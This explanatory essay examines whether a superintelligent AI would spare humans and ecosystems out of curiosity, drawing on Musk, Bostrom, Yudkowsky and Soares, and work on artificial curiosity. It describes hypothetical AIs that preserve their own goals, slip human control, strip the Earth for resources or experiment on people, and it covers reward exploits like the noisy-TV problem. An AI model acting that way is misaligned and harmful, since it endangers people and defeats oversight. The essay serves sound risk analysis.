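# Would an advanced AI preserve humans and ecosystems out of curiosity or need?

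## The argument that a curious AI would keep living things

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about what would happen to people, animals and ecosystems if somebody did. One hopeful view is that it would keep living things because it would find them interesting, informative or useful, even if it cared nothing for their welfare.

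Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the best-known version of this argument in July 2023, in a public audio discussion about his new AI company, xAI. He thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He added that the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids together are probably less interesting than humanity. That April, he had told the television host Tucker Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*).

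Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has made a similar argument. He told The Hindu, in *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), that AIs smarter than people would be "super interested in us" as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, thought intelligent machines would want to keep the planet alive because living things would keep the Earth cool enough for them. Contributors to online forums about AI risk have gone further than Musk, arguing that almost any superintelligence, even one built to make paperclips, would keep humanity as a store of patterns it had yet to learn.

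Whether an AI would keep living things is a separate question from how long it would keep them and in what condition. An AI that held a few thousand people in cages for ten years and then killed them would have "kept us around" only in a loose sense.

### The opposing view

The case against Musk's hope starts from a distinction between two kinds of goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve another goal. If an AI has the final goal of calculating digits of pi, then electricity is an instrumental goal for it. ("Wants" is shorthand in both definitions. It refers to the outcomes that the system chooses its actions to bring about, and implies nothing about feelings.)

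The philosopher Nick Bostrom based two claims on this distinction. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a search for good plans can serve any end. An extremely intelligent system could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a complicated goal in memory, and a system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. He also leaves open whether there are moral facts that a fully rational being would have to obey, since a system could plan extremely well and still lack the faculty needed to appreciate them.

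Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the traits that nobody should assume a superintelligence will have. The cleverest humans are often curious about nature, but greater intelligence alone would not make a machine curious. Its makers might manage to give it curiosity on purpose.

Bostrom's second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. An agent can do more for its final goals if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive. It has similar reasons to keep its final goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Of these, acquiring resources matters most for the fate of the Earth. With advanced enough technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and Bostrom argues that even a modest goal sets no natural limit on the resources an agent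 could use. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, and it would continue as long as it had no better use for those resources.

The default view follows from these two claims together. A superintelligence could easily have final goals that do not involve living things. Living things are made of usable matter, take up land and sunlight, and might interfere. Bostrom remarks that people could be a threat to such an AI and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". The AI would then use the Earth as material. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose final goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want, could do this out of indifference, without any hostility, if it had the power. Schmidhuber, who does not expect this outcome, concedes that humans have exterminated a great many species by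 accident.

The AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would bother to keep humanity only if humans were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences, and that for almost any preference they are not. They make this argument in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even an AI that valued diverse viewpoints, they write, would do better to design many different AI minds, which could differ from one another more than humans do and use less energy.

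The philosophers Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be good at choosing means without preserving its present goals. If they are right, goal preservation would no longer belong on Bostrom's list, but the reason for acquiring resources would remain, since an agent can use resources for whatever goals it has at the time. Their argument might even count against Musk's hope, because a curious AI would then have less reason to protect its curiosity from change.

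### Six premises

Musk's reply to the default view is to give the AI a goal for which living things are valuable, so that it will keep them. This preservation argument needs six premises, most of which his remark leaves unstated.

1. Motive. The AI wants knowledge, either as an end or as a means to something else.
2. Object. Living systems supply more of that knowledge than other uses of the same matter would.
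3. Irreplaceability. Records and simulations cannot substitute for the living originals.
4. Price. The knowledge is worth more to the AI than keeping the living systems costs it.
5. Duration. All of this stays true.
6. Treatment. Being a subject of study is good for the people and animals concerned.

The conclusion is that the AI would practise living preservation indefinitely, and that whatever it preserved would live well. Living preservation means keeping organisms, people or ecosystems alive and functioning, rather than keeping samples, scans or data about them.

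There are two ways to support the first premise, and they lead to rather different AIs. Musk proposes to build curiosity in as a final goal. The forum writers say that nobody needs to build it in, because knowledge helps with any goal. Bostrom partly agrees, since he expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals. But he adds that an agent may have no use for knowledge that does not serve its goals, and that acquiring knowledge takes time and effort. A paperclip-making AI might therefore have reason to learn a great deal about steel but only a little about beetles.

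Premises 2, 3 and 4 amount to a single comparison. Let L be the value to the AI of what it would learn by leaving living things alive. Let R be the value of what it could still learn from records, samples and simulations after destroying them, and let A be what it would gain by putting their matter, land and energy to the best other use. Leaving them alive yields L, and destroying them yields R + A. On these terms, then, the AI spares them only if

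L − R > A.

Musk's comparison with asteroids bears only on L. It makes it plausible that humanity is more informative than a comparable mass of rock, which few people would deny, but it gives no reason to think that R is small. Bare rock is also the wrong stand-in for A, since a superintelligence could presumably arrange the same atoms into something more interesting.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk in *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (2026) whether humans, even if they are more interesting than rocks, are as interesting as what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, all much like the ones the AI already had, and that the AI "would then lose the information associated with humanity". This is a better argument than the one about asteroids, because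 it compares what the AI would gain with what it would lose. It assumes, however, that the robots would be nearly identical. Patel suggested that an AI could make a million different varieties, though he acknowledged that it might do so in other star systems and leave humans on Earth.

To see how much depends on each premise, suppose a superintelligence is deciding whether to cover an inhabited island with solar panels. If all six premises are true, the islanders stay, along with their forest and reef, and they do well. If only premise 3 is false, the AI scans the islanders, sequences everything in the forest, stores the results and builds its panels, leaving nothing on the island alive. If only premise 6 is false, everything survives, but the AI experiments on the islanders. It might give half of them a disease and use the other half for comparison.

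If premise 1 fails instead, the AI does not even want the database. Without premise 2, it clears the island for a more informative experiment, and without premise 4, it accepts the loss of knowledge in exchange for the electricity. If premise 5 fails, the island lasts until the AI has learned enough. Premises 1 to 4 therefore concern whether living things survive, premise 5 how long they survive, and premise 6 their condition.

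Scott Alexander, a blogger who replied to Musk within days, described several of these outcomes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Against premise 6, he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom benefit. He adds that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Against premise 5, he recalls that scientists have occasionally set up colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown. He also asks whether an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years might prefer to replace us with sentient lizard-people, which would contradict premise 2.

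Alexander himself predicts that the AI would scan everybody, destroy the originals as inconvenient, and run simulations of them, many of low fidelity. Eventually it would lose interest in people and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He offers no measurements, and some of the details are jokes, but his objection does not depend on the details being right. Musk claimed that curiosity would make an AI safe, and each of Alexander's stories describes an AI that is as curious as Musk wants and still does terrible things.

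Yudkowsky and Soares challenge premises 2 and 4. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of their supplement, they argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an especially efficient use of resources for producing truths. This argument applies if the AI wants to prove as many theorems as possible, since computers can do that more efficiently than people. But if it wants to know what human societies will do next, as Musk imagines, that efficiency doesn't matter, and the dispute is over premise 3, whether the AI could learn the same things from a simulation.

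The argument needs every premise to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give the full conclusion about 26%. Leaving out the premise about treatment raises the figure to about 33%, but that is the chance of survival on whatever terms the AI chose. The 80% is only an illustration, and these figures cover only one route to survival.

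### Kindness, trade and obedience

This argument is easy to confuse with others, the most familiar of which relies on kindness. A kind AI would have the welfare of living things among its final goals, so unlike a merely curious AI, it would still have a reason to treat people well after learning everything about them. Musk deliberately chose not to rely on morality. *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* (NBC San Diego, 2023) reports his objection that programming morality into an AI means deciding whose morality to use, and his worry that the result could flip into its opposite.

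Trade requires people to have something that the AI wants and that they can withhold. A superintelligence could probably observe humans without their agreement, just as a researcher collects data from a mouse without bargaining with it. This difference between trade and observation also limits what some popular objections can prove. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares note that in chess a human and an AI working together now play worse than the AI alone. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would want human help, but it has little bearing on whether it would want to watch humans play.

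The safety of an obedient AI depends on human control. Alexander prefers this kind of AI because people can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it begins vivisecting someone. An AI whose basic goal is curiosity need not listen. Musk's answer, in effect, is that this control will not last. He told Patel that he does not think humans will control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that the best available course is to give it the right values. The preservation argument appeals to people who share that expectation because it is meant to work after humans lose control.

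Two further arguments for why an AI would keep living things don't depend on curiosity. The first is that an AI would need them. Lovelock's claim about a cool planet is one example, and Musk suggested another in a later interview. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*, he doubted that digital minds would be resilient enough to stay reliable, and thought that humans could serve as a safeguard if such systems proved vulnerable.

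The other argument compares an AI's treatment of us with our treatment of other species. When Patel observed that humans study the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it, Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them. Schmidhuber makes a similar comparison with frogs, which are still numerous although people are much smarter. Scientific interest may account for some of that protection, but people also protect animals out of affection, for moral reasons or because the law requires it. An AI would need a similar motive for the comparison to apply.

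## Curiosity as a goal and information as a means

The first premise of the preservation argument is that a superintelligence would want knowledge. People who call an AI "curious" may mean that it feels curiosity, that it wants knowledge for its own sake, or only that it looks things up when the answers are useful, and these would have different consequences for a forest.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same online supplement as their other replies, describes human curiosity as a complicated feeling made up of several reactions. People feel an urge to investigate, enjoy getting the answer, and approve of that enjoyment, so knowledge comes to seem worth having in itself. They also warm to curiosity in other animals, and may feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. Each of these reactions needs its own machinery in the brain,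 and a mind could have one without the others.

An AI with a final goal of knowing would choose actions that increase its knowledge, even if it felt nothing and the knowledge helped with nothing else. Musk proposes to build roughly this kind of AI, but the goal doesn't include fondness for what the AI studies. Musk's hope may be appealing partly because curious people often have that fondness, as naturalists who are curious about badgers usually like them too.

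An AI can seek useful information without feeling curious or having knowledge as a final goal. In a pessimistic story in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), a paperclip-making AI does research only to improve its technology, and erases all records of human history because it can turn their atoms into paperclips. Some machine-learning researchers call this kind of inquiry "curiosity". *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses the word to mean gathering only the information that a task requires.

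### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides. Suppose an AI needs a factory and has two designs. Design A yields 100 units of whatever the AI values, for certain. Design B imitates the way a forest fungus breaks down wood. It yields 180 if the chemistry works on a large scale and 40 if it does not, and the AI gives it a 40% chance of working. On average, B yields

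0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 40 = 96.

Without further research, the AI builds A and gets 100. Now suppose it can study the fungus first and find out for certain whether B would work. It will then build B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no, which yields on average

0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 = 132.

The knowledge is therefore worth 132 − 100 = 32, and the AI should give up no more than that to get it. A less reliable study is worth less. If it gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the AI would still act on the result but would expect only 118.4, so the study would be worth 18.4. If design A yielded 200, the study would be worth nothing, because no result could change the AI's choice.

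The fungus grows in a forest, and the land under the forest is worth 50 to the AI for other purposes. If the AI has to choose between studying the forest and clearing it, it will clear the forest, because studying it is worth only 32. It would do so even if records and samples could teach it nothing. If the AI can finish its study before it needs the land, it will study the forest and clear it a little later.

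Information is worth more when the AI's plans are larger. An AI that planned ten such factories would gain 320 from the same discovery, and would leave the forest alone until it had made that discovery. A superintelligence with enormous projects could therefore have reason to study much of the living world. But each reason applies only to a particular decision, and once the AI knows whether design B works, studying the fungus again doesn't help with the factory.

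### Why an AI need not love discovery

The forum writers are mostly right that knowledge helps with any goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject the inference that every superintelligence would therefore come to love learning. They grant that an agent with no interest in finding anything out would do badly, and might even die because of a fact it had never bothered to learn. Animals probably evolved curiosity for that reason. But an agent can seek information without delighting in discovery. It can estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, as in the factory example, and go and get it when the expected benefit outweighs the effort and resources required.

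One objection is that often nobody can estimate whether an investigation will be worthwhile. Someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds buried treasure could not have calculated beforehand that digging was a good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people find this story plausible because they already know that poking at odd things is sometimes worthwhile. An AI could learn the same lesson from past cases and turn it into a policy, such as always investigating strange squawking noises but investigating discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. It could then adjust the policy as results came in, much faster than evolution adjusts an instinct. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity is not especially well tuned. For a long time people were satisfied to hear that Thor threw lightning bolts when he was angry, while students who learn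 how lightning really works often find the mathematics boring.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known illustration is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Suppose someone urges this AI to give itself a love of discovery. It can correctly predict that its later self would be glad of the change and would not want to reverse it, but also that its later self would use some of its resources for discovery, leaving fewer for cubes. It declines because it judges the proposal by its current goal. A person would likewise refuse a pill that made titanium cubes the only thing they cared about, however happy they might be afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a pill for curiosity with a drug that makes people love opening car doors. Drivers open car doors because they need to get into their cars. Enjoying it would not help them buy groceries, and enjoying it too much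 might keep them from making the trip at all.

The cube argument seems right about an AI that starts without a love of discovery, but the same reasoning implies that an AI that already had one would keep it. An AI with knowing as a final goal would use that goal to judge any proposal to drop it, and would refuse, as the cube-maker does. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. That is plausible if the drive is only a means to something else. But if the AI wants the knowledge itself, a calculation that skips every question without a practical use is a worse way of getting what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, which limits the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that do not otherwise prefer the emotional way. What an AI wants to begin with therefore matters a great deal, and its training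 will largely determine that.

### What training might leave behind

Evolution turned habits that were useful to our ancestors into things that people value for their own sake, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that training could do something similar to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They expect these to be unlike human curiosity, but they do not claim that every AI will value information only for its usefulness.

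Some experimental evidence suggests that exploration can arise without any special reward for it. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a small language model to play simple games purely for points. In one game, it chose among three levers that gave points with different, unknown probabilities. These probabilities stayed the same for 30 rounds on average before changing. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play by someone who already knows the best lever, the model scored 0.70, while two standard methods with exploration built in scored 0.61 and 0.50. When the probabilities changed after every round, so that nothing the model learned could help it later, its score fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from chance. Shortening its memory far enough also reduced its play to chance. These scores measure exploration only indirectly, because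 a model that kept exploring in a game that changes every round would gain no points from it.

In their other game, played on a small grid with holes to avoid, the model explored widely in the early rounds and later kept mostly to routes that led to the goal. In some runs it found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring. An AI with this kind of interest in a forest would lose that interest once it found a good enough factory design.

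These are toy problems. Even when Rentschler and Roberts trained the model to maximise only the immediate payoff, it still tried out different levers, so it can't have been exploring to get a larger payoff later. They suspect that a kind of randomness in the model's estimates was responsible, so some behaviour that looks like curiosity may be neither a goal nor a means to one.

A stronger argument for curiosity as a real drive is that nobody could list everything there is to learn from a rainforest. The textbook calculation of information's value adds up the benefit of every possible answer to a question, which is easy when comparing two factory designs but can't be done for millions of species. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more generally that no agent can decide what to do by listing and scoring all the consequences of its options. Even a chess game, with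 about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows some 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, and real-world options aren't limited in this way. Animals cope by relying on many partial signals of what matters, and he counts curiosity among them. An AI might need something similar, because a standing inclination to look into unfamiliar things could take less computation than working out the value of each one.

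Engineers have built curiosity into learning systems for years, partly because a system may otherwise never find rewards that are rare. But an exploration bonus that never fades can keep a system busy with things it already understands and steer it away from the best solution, according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Some bonuses even reward a system for watching known randomness, from which it learns nothing, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows.

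In answering the buried-treasure objection, Yudkowsky and Soares grant much of the case for a general exploratory habit. An AI with a policy of investigating oddities would behave in much the same way as an AI with a drive to investigate them, as long as the information gained was worth the resources used. Once it wasn't, the first AI would revise its policy, while the second would keep investigating. Efficiency can therefore explain why an AI would acquire the habit, but not why it would keep it after that point.

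Training on human writing might also give an AI human values, which would be better than curiosity. Heylighen argues that language models absorb these values along with human knowledge, because authors' values influence which words they write next. If someone asks a model to design a system for maximising paperclip production, it may propose exotic new materials, but he thinks it will never suggest feeding people into the machinery, since almost nothing in its training data makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, offers a small test of a related idea. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives tumours to every living person to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether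 it would do the same if it were a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It answered no and gave moral reasons.

If AIs do inherit human values, they would have reasons besides curiosity to preserve living things, since people write about forests with affection and alarm as well as interest. But people also write logging contracts and reports of experiments on animals, so the inherited values would be mixed. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it could tell what people would think of the tumour plan, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do when acting on its own, especially since developers also train models by reinforcing whatever solves the problem.

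Heylighen's own account also limits the reassurance. He says language models have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", and thinks that, outside conversations with users, these preferences don't persist as an animal's values do. That eases the worry about a relentless paperclip-maker, but it also means that such a model would have no lasting final goal of knowing. He adds that AI agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently could evolve values that conflict with ours, and might compete with people for electricity.

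### How much do convergence arguments show?

The default view and the forum writers' argument both rely on what is useful for almost any goal to predict what a superintelligence would do. Several philosophers doubt that such arguments can support confident predictions, and their doubts apply to both conclusions.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop to hoard resources. By the same reasoning, it would be foolish to stop to gather information it didn't need for the errand, such as by studying cows.

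To see what can be predicted about an AI whose desires are unknown, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random. Each fully specified outcome gets a score for how much she wants it. The scores are independent, and no outcome is more likely than another to score well. Gallow proves that, given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If her desires can concern her acts as well as their results, and she has n acts to choose from, she has at least a 1/2^(n−1) probability of picking each one. For example, if she can study a forest, clear it or ignore it, each option has at least a 25% chance, so none can have more than a 50% chance.

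Gallow does find that Sia tends towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires in many simple cases, and towards acts that allow her more choices later. She has no general tendency towards survival, greater intelligence or more resources. The tendency towards later choices might favour leaving a forest standing, since Sia could still clear it tomorrow, but in one of Gallow's examples it also favours playing Russian roulette, because a survivor gets to choose again. A tendency may also be very slight. For example, a person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

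Random desires are an odd stand-in for the goals that training would give a real system. An AI that wants titanium cubes will generally want more of them, and so has a use for more titanium. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of the convergence claim against Gallow and others. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people in this debate. Tarsney counts both resources and information as forms of power, so a superintelligence in that position would have reason to seek both. This doesn't settle whether it would choose a forest's land or the information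 the forest holds if it could have only one.

Thorstad also points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict catastrophe, someone must show that an AI would pursue power so far that it permanently disempowered humanity. The forum writers must meet an equally demanding standard by showing that an AI would want information from living things so badly that it would leave a planet's worth of material alone to get it. An AI could find living things informative, and spend some effort studying them, without wanting the information that much.

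### What each kind of curiosity would protect

The AI with the factory would give up at most 32 to keep the forest, and only until it has its answer. If this AI had knowing as a final goal and valued understanding the forest at 60 for its own sake, that value alone would outweigh the 50 that the land would bring. It wouldn't fall to zero when the factory opened, and would decline only as the AI ran out of things it wanted to know about the forest.

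Human-style curiosity might give animals more protection, since people often grow fond of what they study. An AI that shared this fondness might care how the animals were doing as well as what it could learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to develop this particular emotion on its own, and nothing in the replies to them makes it likely.

Musk's hope therefore depends on the AI having curiosity as a final goal, which somebody would have to build in or training would have to produce by luck. Even then, the AI would have to be curious about forests. If it were just as curious about prime numbers instead, it could clear the trees to power its search for the next prime.

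## What a curious machine would find interesting

Whether a curious AI would study forests or prime numbers depends on what its curiosity rewards. Engineers have to define this exactly, because a learning system needs a number to maximise. They have several precise definitions of artificial curiosity, a reward built into a learning system for novelty, surprise or learning itself. The second premise of the preservation argument depends on whether living things would supply more of what the AI wants than anything else it could do with the same matter, and these definitions give different answers.

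### Four definitions of curiosity

The simplest definition rewards prediction error. The learner guesses what it will observe next, and it earns more when the guess is worse:

reward = −log₂ P(what it observes next)

P is the probability the learner gave that observation beforehand. The learner earns 1 bit for an event it gave a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits for one it gave a probability of 1/1,024. Schmidhuber used a reward of this kind in 1990. He later admitted in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that it relied on the optimistic assumption that a learner with a high error would go on to improve.

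Information gain, which some researchers call Bayesian surprise, measures how far an observation changes the learner's beliefs. The learner starts with a probability for each of several hypotheses and revises these when it sees something:

reward = the sum, over all hypotheses h, of P_after(h) × log₂ [P_after(h) / P_before(h)]

Suppose a robot thinks the frogs in a pond are equally likely to spawn in March or in May. It finds spawn in March, so the probability it assigns to March rises from 0.5 to 1, and it earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If it tosses a coin it knows to be fair, it earns nothing, because the result doesn't change its beliefs about the coin. Under the first definition, the same toss would earn 1 bit.

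Schmidhuber's best-known definition is compression progress, the number of bits a learner saves when it finds a shorter description of what it has already observed:

reward = old description length − new description length

Both description lengths cover the same observations and include the bits needed to state whatever rules the learner is using. Suppose a learner can describe 1,000 observed bits in 800, then notices a pattern that shortens the description to 600. Its reward is the 200 bits saved. If it looks at the same thing again, it finds no further pattern and gets no reward. Schmidhuber gives Newton's law of gravity as an example of a large saving, since one short formula shortens the record of many falling apples.

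He thinks the same principle explains much of human taste. People choosing a song want one with a pattern they haven't learned yet but soon could, rather than one they have just heard ten times in a row or one so strange that it sounds arbitrary. He also recalls learning to juggle three balls and noticing in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

The fourth definition comes from theory. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher and has no goal except to explore its world completely. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to worlds that contain chance. Their agent picks the plan with the highest total information gain that it can expect over its lifetime of m steps:

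value of a plan = expected (gain at step 1 + gain at step 2 + … + gain at step m)

The agent considers every world that a computer program could generate, and it starts by giving simpler worlds a higher probability. No real computer could carry out the full calculation, so the agent serves as an ideal of how a perfectly curious agent would behave. Orseau and colleagues show that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

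A closely related agent looks for the observations it expects to find most improbable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the two agents have the same goals in a world without chance. In a world with chance, noise distracts the related agent from finding out which world it is in.

### The noisy TV

Imagine a robot exploring a building in which one television shows random static. If the robot is rewarded for prediction error, the static will keep producing reward, because the robot can never learn to predict the next picture. The robot stops in front of the television and sees no more of the building. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead of errors. A robot with that reward would leave the static, and it would also leave a dark room, where it could already predict everything.

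*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the first large test of agents driven by curiosity alone. The researchers trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for prediction error. The agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that a game had ended. The researchers used the scores only to measure how well the agents played.

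The curious agents outscored an agent that acted at random in 75% of the Atari games with one way of representing the screen, and in 70% with another. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so a curious agent has a reason to keep hitting them. The agent also learned to stay alive, because dying returned it to an opening position that it could already predict. In a few games, such as Atlantis and IceHockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

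Burda and colleagues suspect that the agents scored well partly because game designers are skilled at laying out games so that a curious player makes progress. Nobody laid out the Earth so that a curious machine would leave it intact. The researchers also had to decide what the agents should try to predict. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error. Anyone who wanted an AI to be curious about a forest would similarly have to choose which features of the forest mattered.

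The study also included a three-dimensional maze containing a television that the agent could control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compares this to handing the agent a remote control. The agent could reward itself at any time by producing unpredictable pictures, without getting any further through the maze.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures how much this kind of distraction can impair learning. Its test world is a grid of 900 squares. On half of them, what the agent sees follows rules it can learn, and on the other half it sees 200 new random digits at every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent with Schmidhuber's original reward had an average prediction error of 7.11 on the learnable squares. That is close to 7.07, the lowest average error possible on the random squares, so the agent had apparently learned almost nothing.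 An agent with his later reward for improvement reduced its error on the learnable squares to 2.94.

A superintelligence rewarded for prediction error might well be fascinated by a rainforest, where unpredictable things happen all the time. But a box of electronic noise would give it more surprises per kilogram and per watt. By this measure, the box also ranks above humanity, which probably ranks above Musk's asteroids.

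### Curiosity rewards in language models

Engineers now use similar rewards to train large language models. A model learning to solve mathematical problems typically gets a reward only for its final answer, and it can settle into a few ways of reasoning before trying better ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists bonuses for novelty or curiosity among five ways to make such a model explore more widely.

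The method in *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often a model has already reasoned along similar lines and gives it a bonus for less familiar reasoning. The paper reports significantly better results than strong existing methods on difficult reasoning tests. *CDE* (2025) describes a bonus for answers to which the model itself assigns a low probability. This brings back the noisy-TV problem, because a language model can earn the bonus by writing improbable nonsense. The method therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the reward for answering correctly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly adds a penalty so that a few extremely improbable words cannot earn most of the bonus.

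These bonuses all reward unusual reasoning about problems that somebody else has set, so a model could earn them without learning anything new about the outside world. The phone-operating agent in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) is closer to ordinary curiosity because it looks up information when it is unsure how an unfamiliar app works, but it does so only to operate the app. Curiosity rewards do seem to help language models solve problems, but none of these methods gives a model a reason to take an interest in living things.

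### Earth, Mars and measures of complexity

The standard mathematical measure of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, does not capture the kind of complexity that most people would say makes the Earth more interesting than Mars. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a complete description of an object. A thousand coin tosses need a program of about 1,000 bits, since there is usually no shorter way to specify them than to list them. A crystal needs only a short program that describes one small unit and repeats it. Random noise therefore gets the highest score, and a hot gas would score higher than a frog with the same number of atoms.

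Two other measures come closer to what people mean. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program that produces an object takes to run. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd later proposed effective complexity, the length of a short description of an object's regularities that leaves out its random details.

| | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
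|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Highest | Low, because the program only copies out a list | Low, because it has almost no regularities |
| Crystal | Low | Low, because repeating a unit takes little work | Low, because it has only a few regularities |
| Organism | In between | High, if the program has to retrace its evolution | High, because genes, organs and behaviour all have patterns |

The bottom row relies on informal arguments. Evolution has run for billions of years, and any very short account of a frog would probably have to reproduce much of that history. But nobody has calculated the depth of a frog, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given object. To measure effective complexity, someone also has to decide which features of the frog are regularities and which are accidents.

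Even so, these measures support much of the intuition about Mars. Mars has rock layers, dust storms and some interesting chemistry, but the Earth has all of those and several million species, so it is hard to see how Mars could have more regularities. Bennett also showed that a quick process is very unlikely to turn shallow objects into a deep one. A superintelligence could not quickly make something as deep as a rainforest, which partly answers the suggestion that it would rearrange our atoms into something better. However, it could run a large artificial world for a very long time, and the result might be deeper than the rainforest.

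The measures are less useful for deciding how much of the Earth to keep. A second patch of the same forest has nearly the same regularities as the first, so an AI that valued effective complexity might want to keep only one patch of each kind of forest and use the rest for other purposes.

Measures of complexity also leave out the observer. A physics textbook is just as complex after a reader has learned it, but less interesting. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines interestingness as the compression progress a learner can expect from further work on something. Under this definition, logical depth matters because a learner can keep finding shorter descriptions of a deep object even after an enormous amount of computation, and so could keep earning rewards from it for a long time.

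How interesting an object is also depends on what the learner already knows. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say a new object may be noise to the learner, may contain a pattern of its own, or may reveal a shorter description of things the learner has already stored. They consider the last case the most interesting.

The best argument in Musk's favour is probably that an AI trained on human writing would have a reason to study people, animals and places. It has already absorbed an enormous amount of data about them, and by watching them it might discover patterns that explain millions of pages at once. It would be unlikely to find such patterns in Martian dust. Such an AI might also pick up our sense of what is interesting. Some researchers already successfully use language models to choose worthwhile tasks for other learning systems. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this will work in general,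 because a machine with different knowledge and a different way of learning may make progress on different things.

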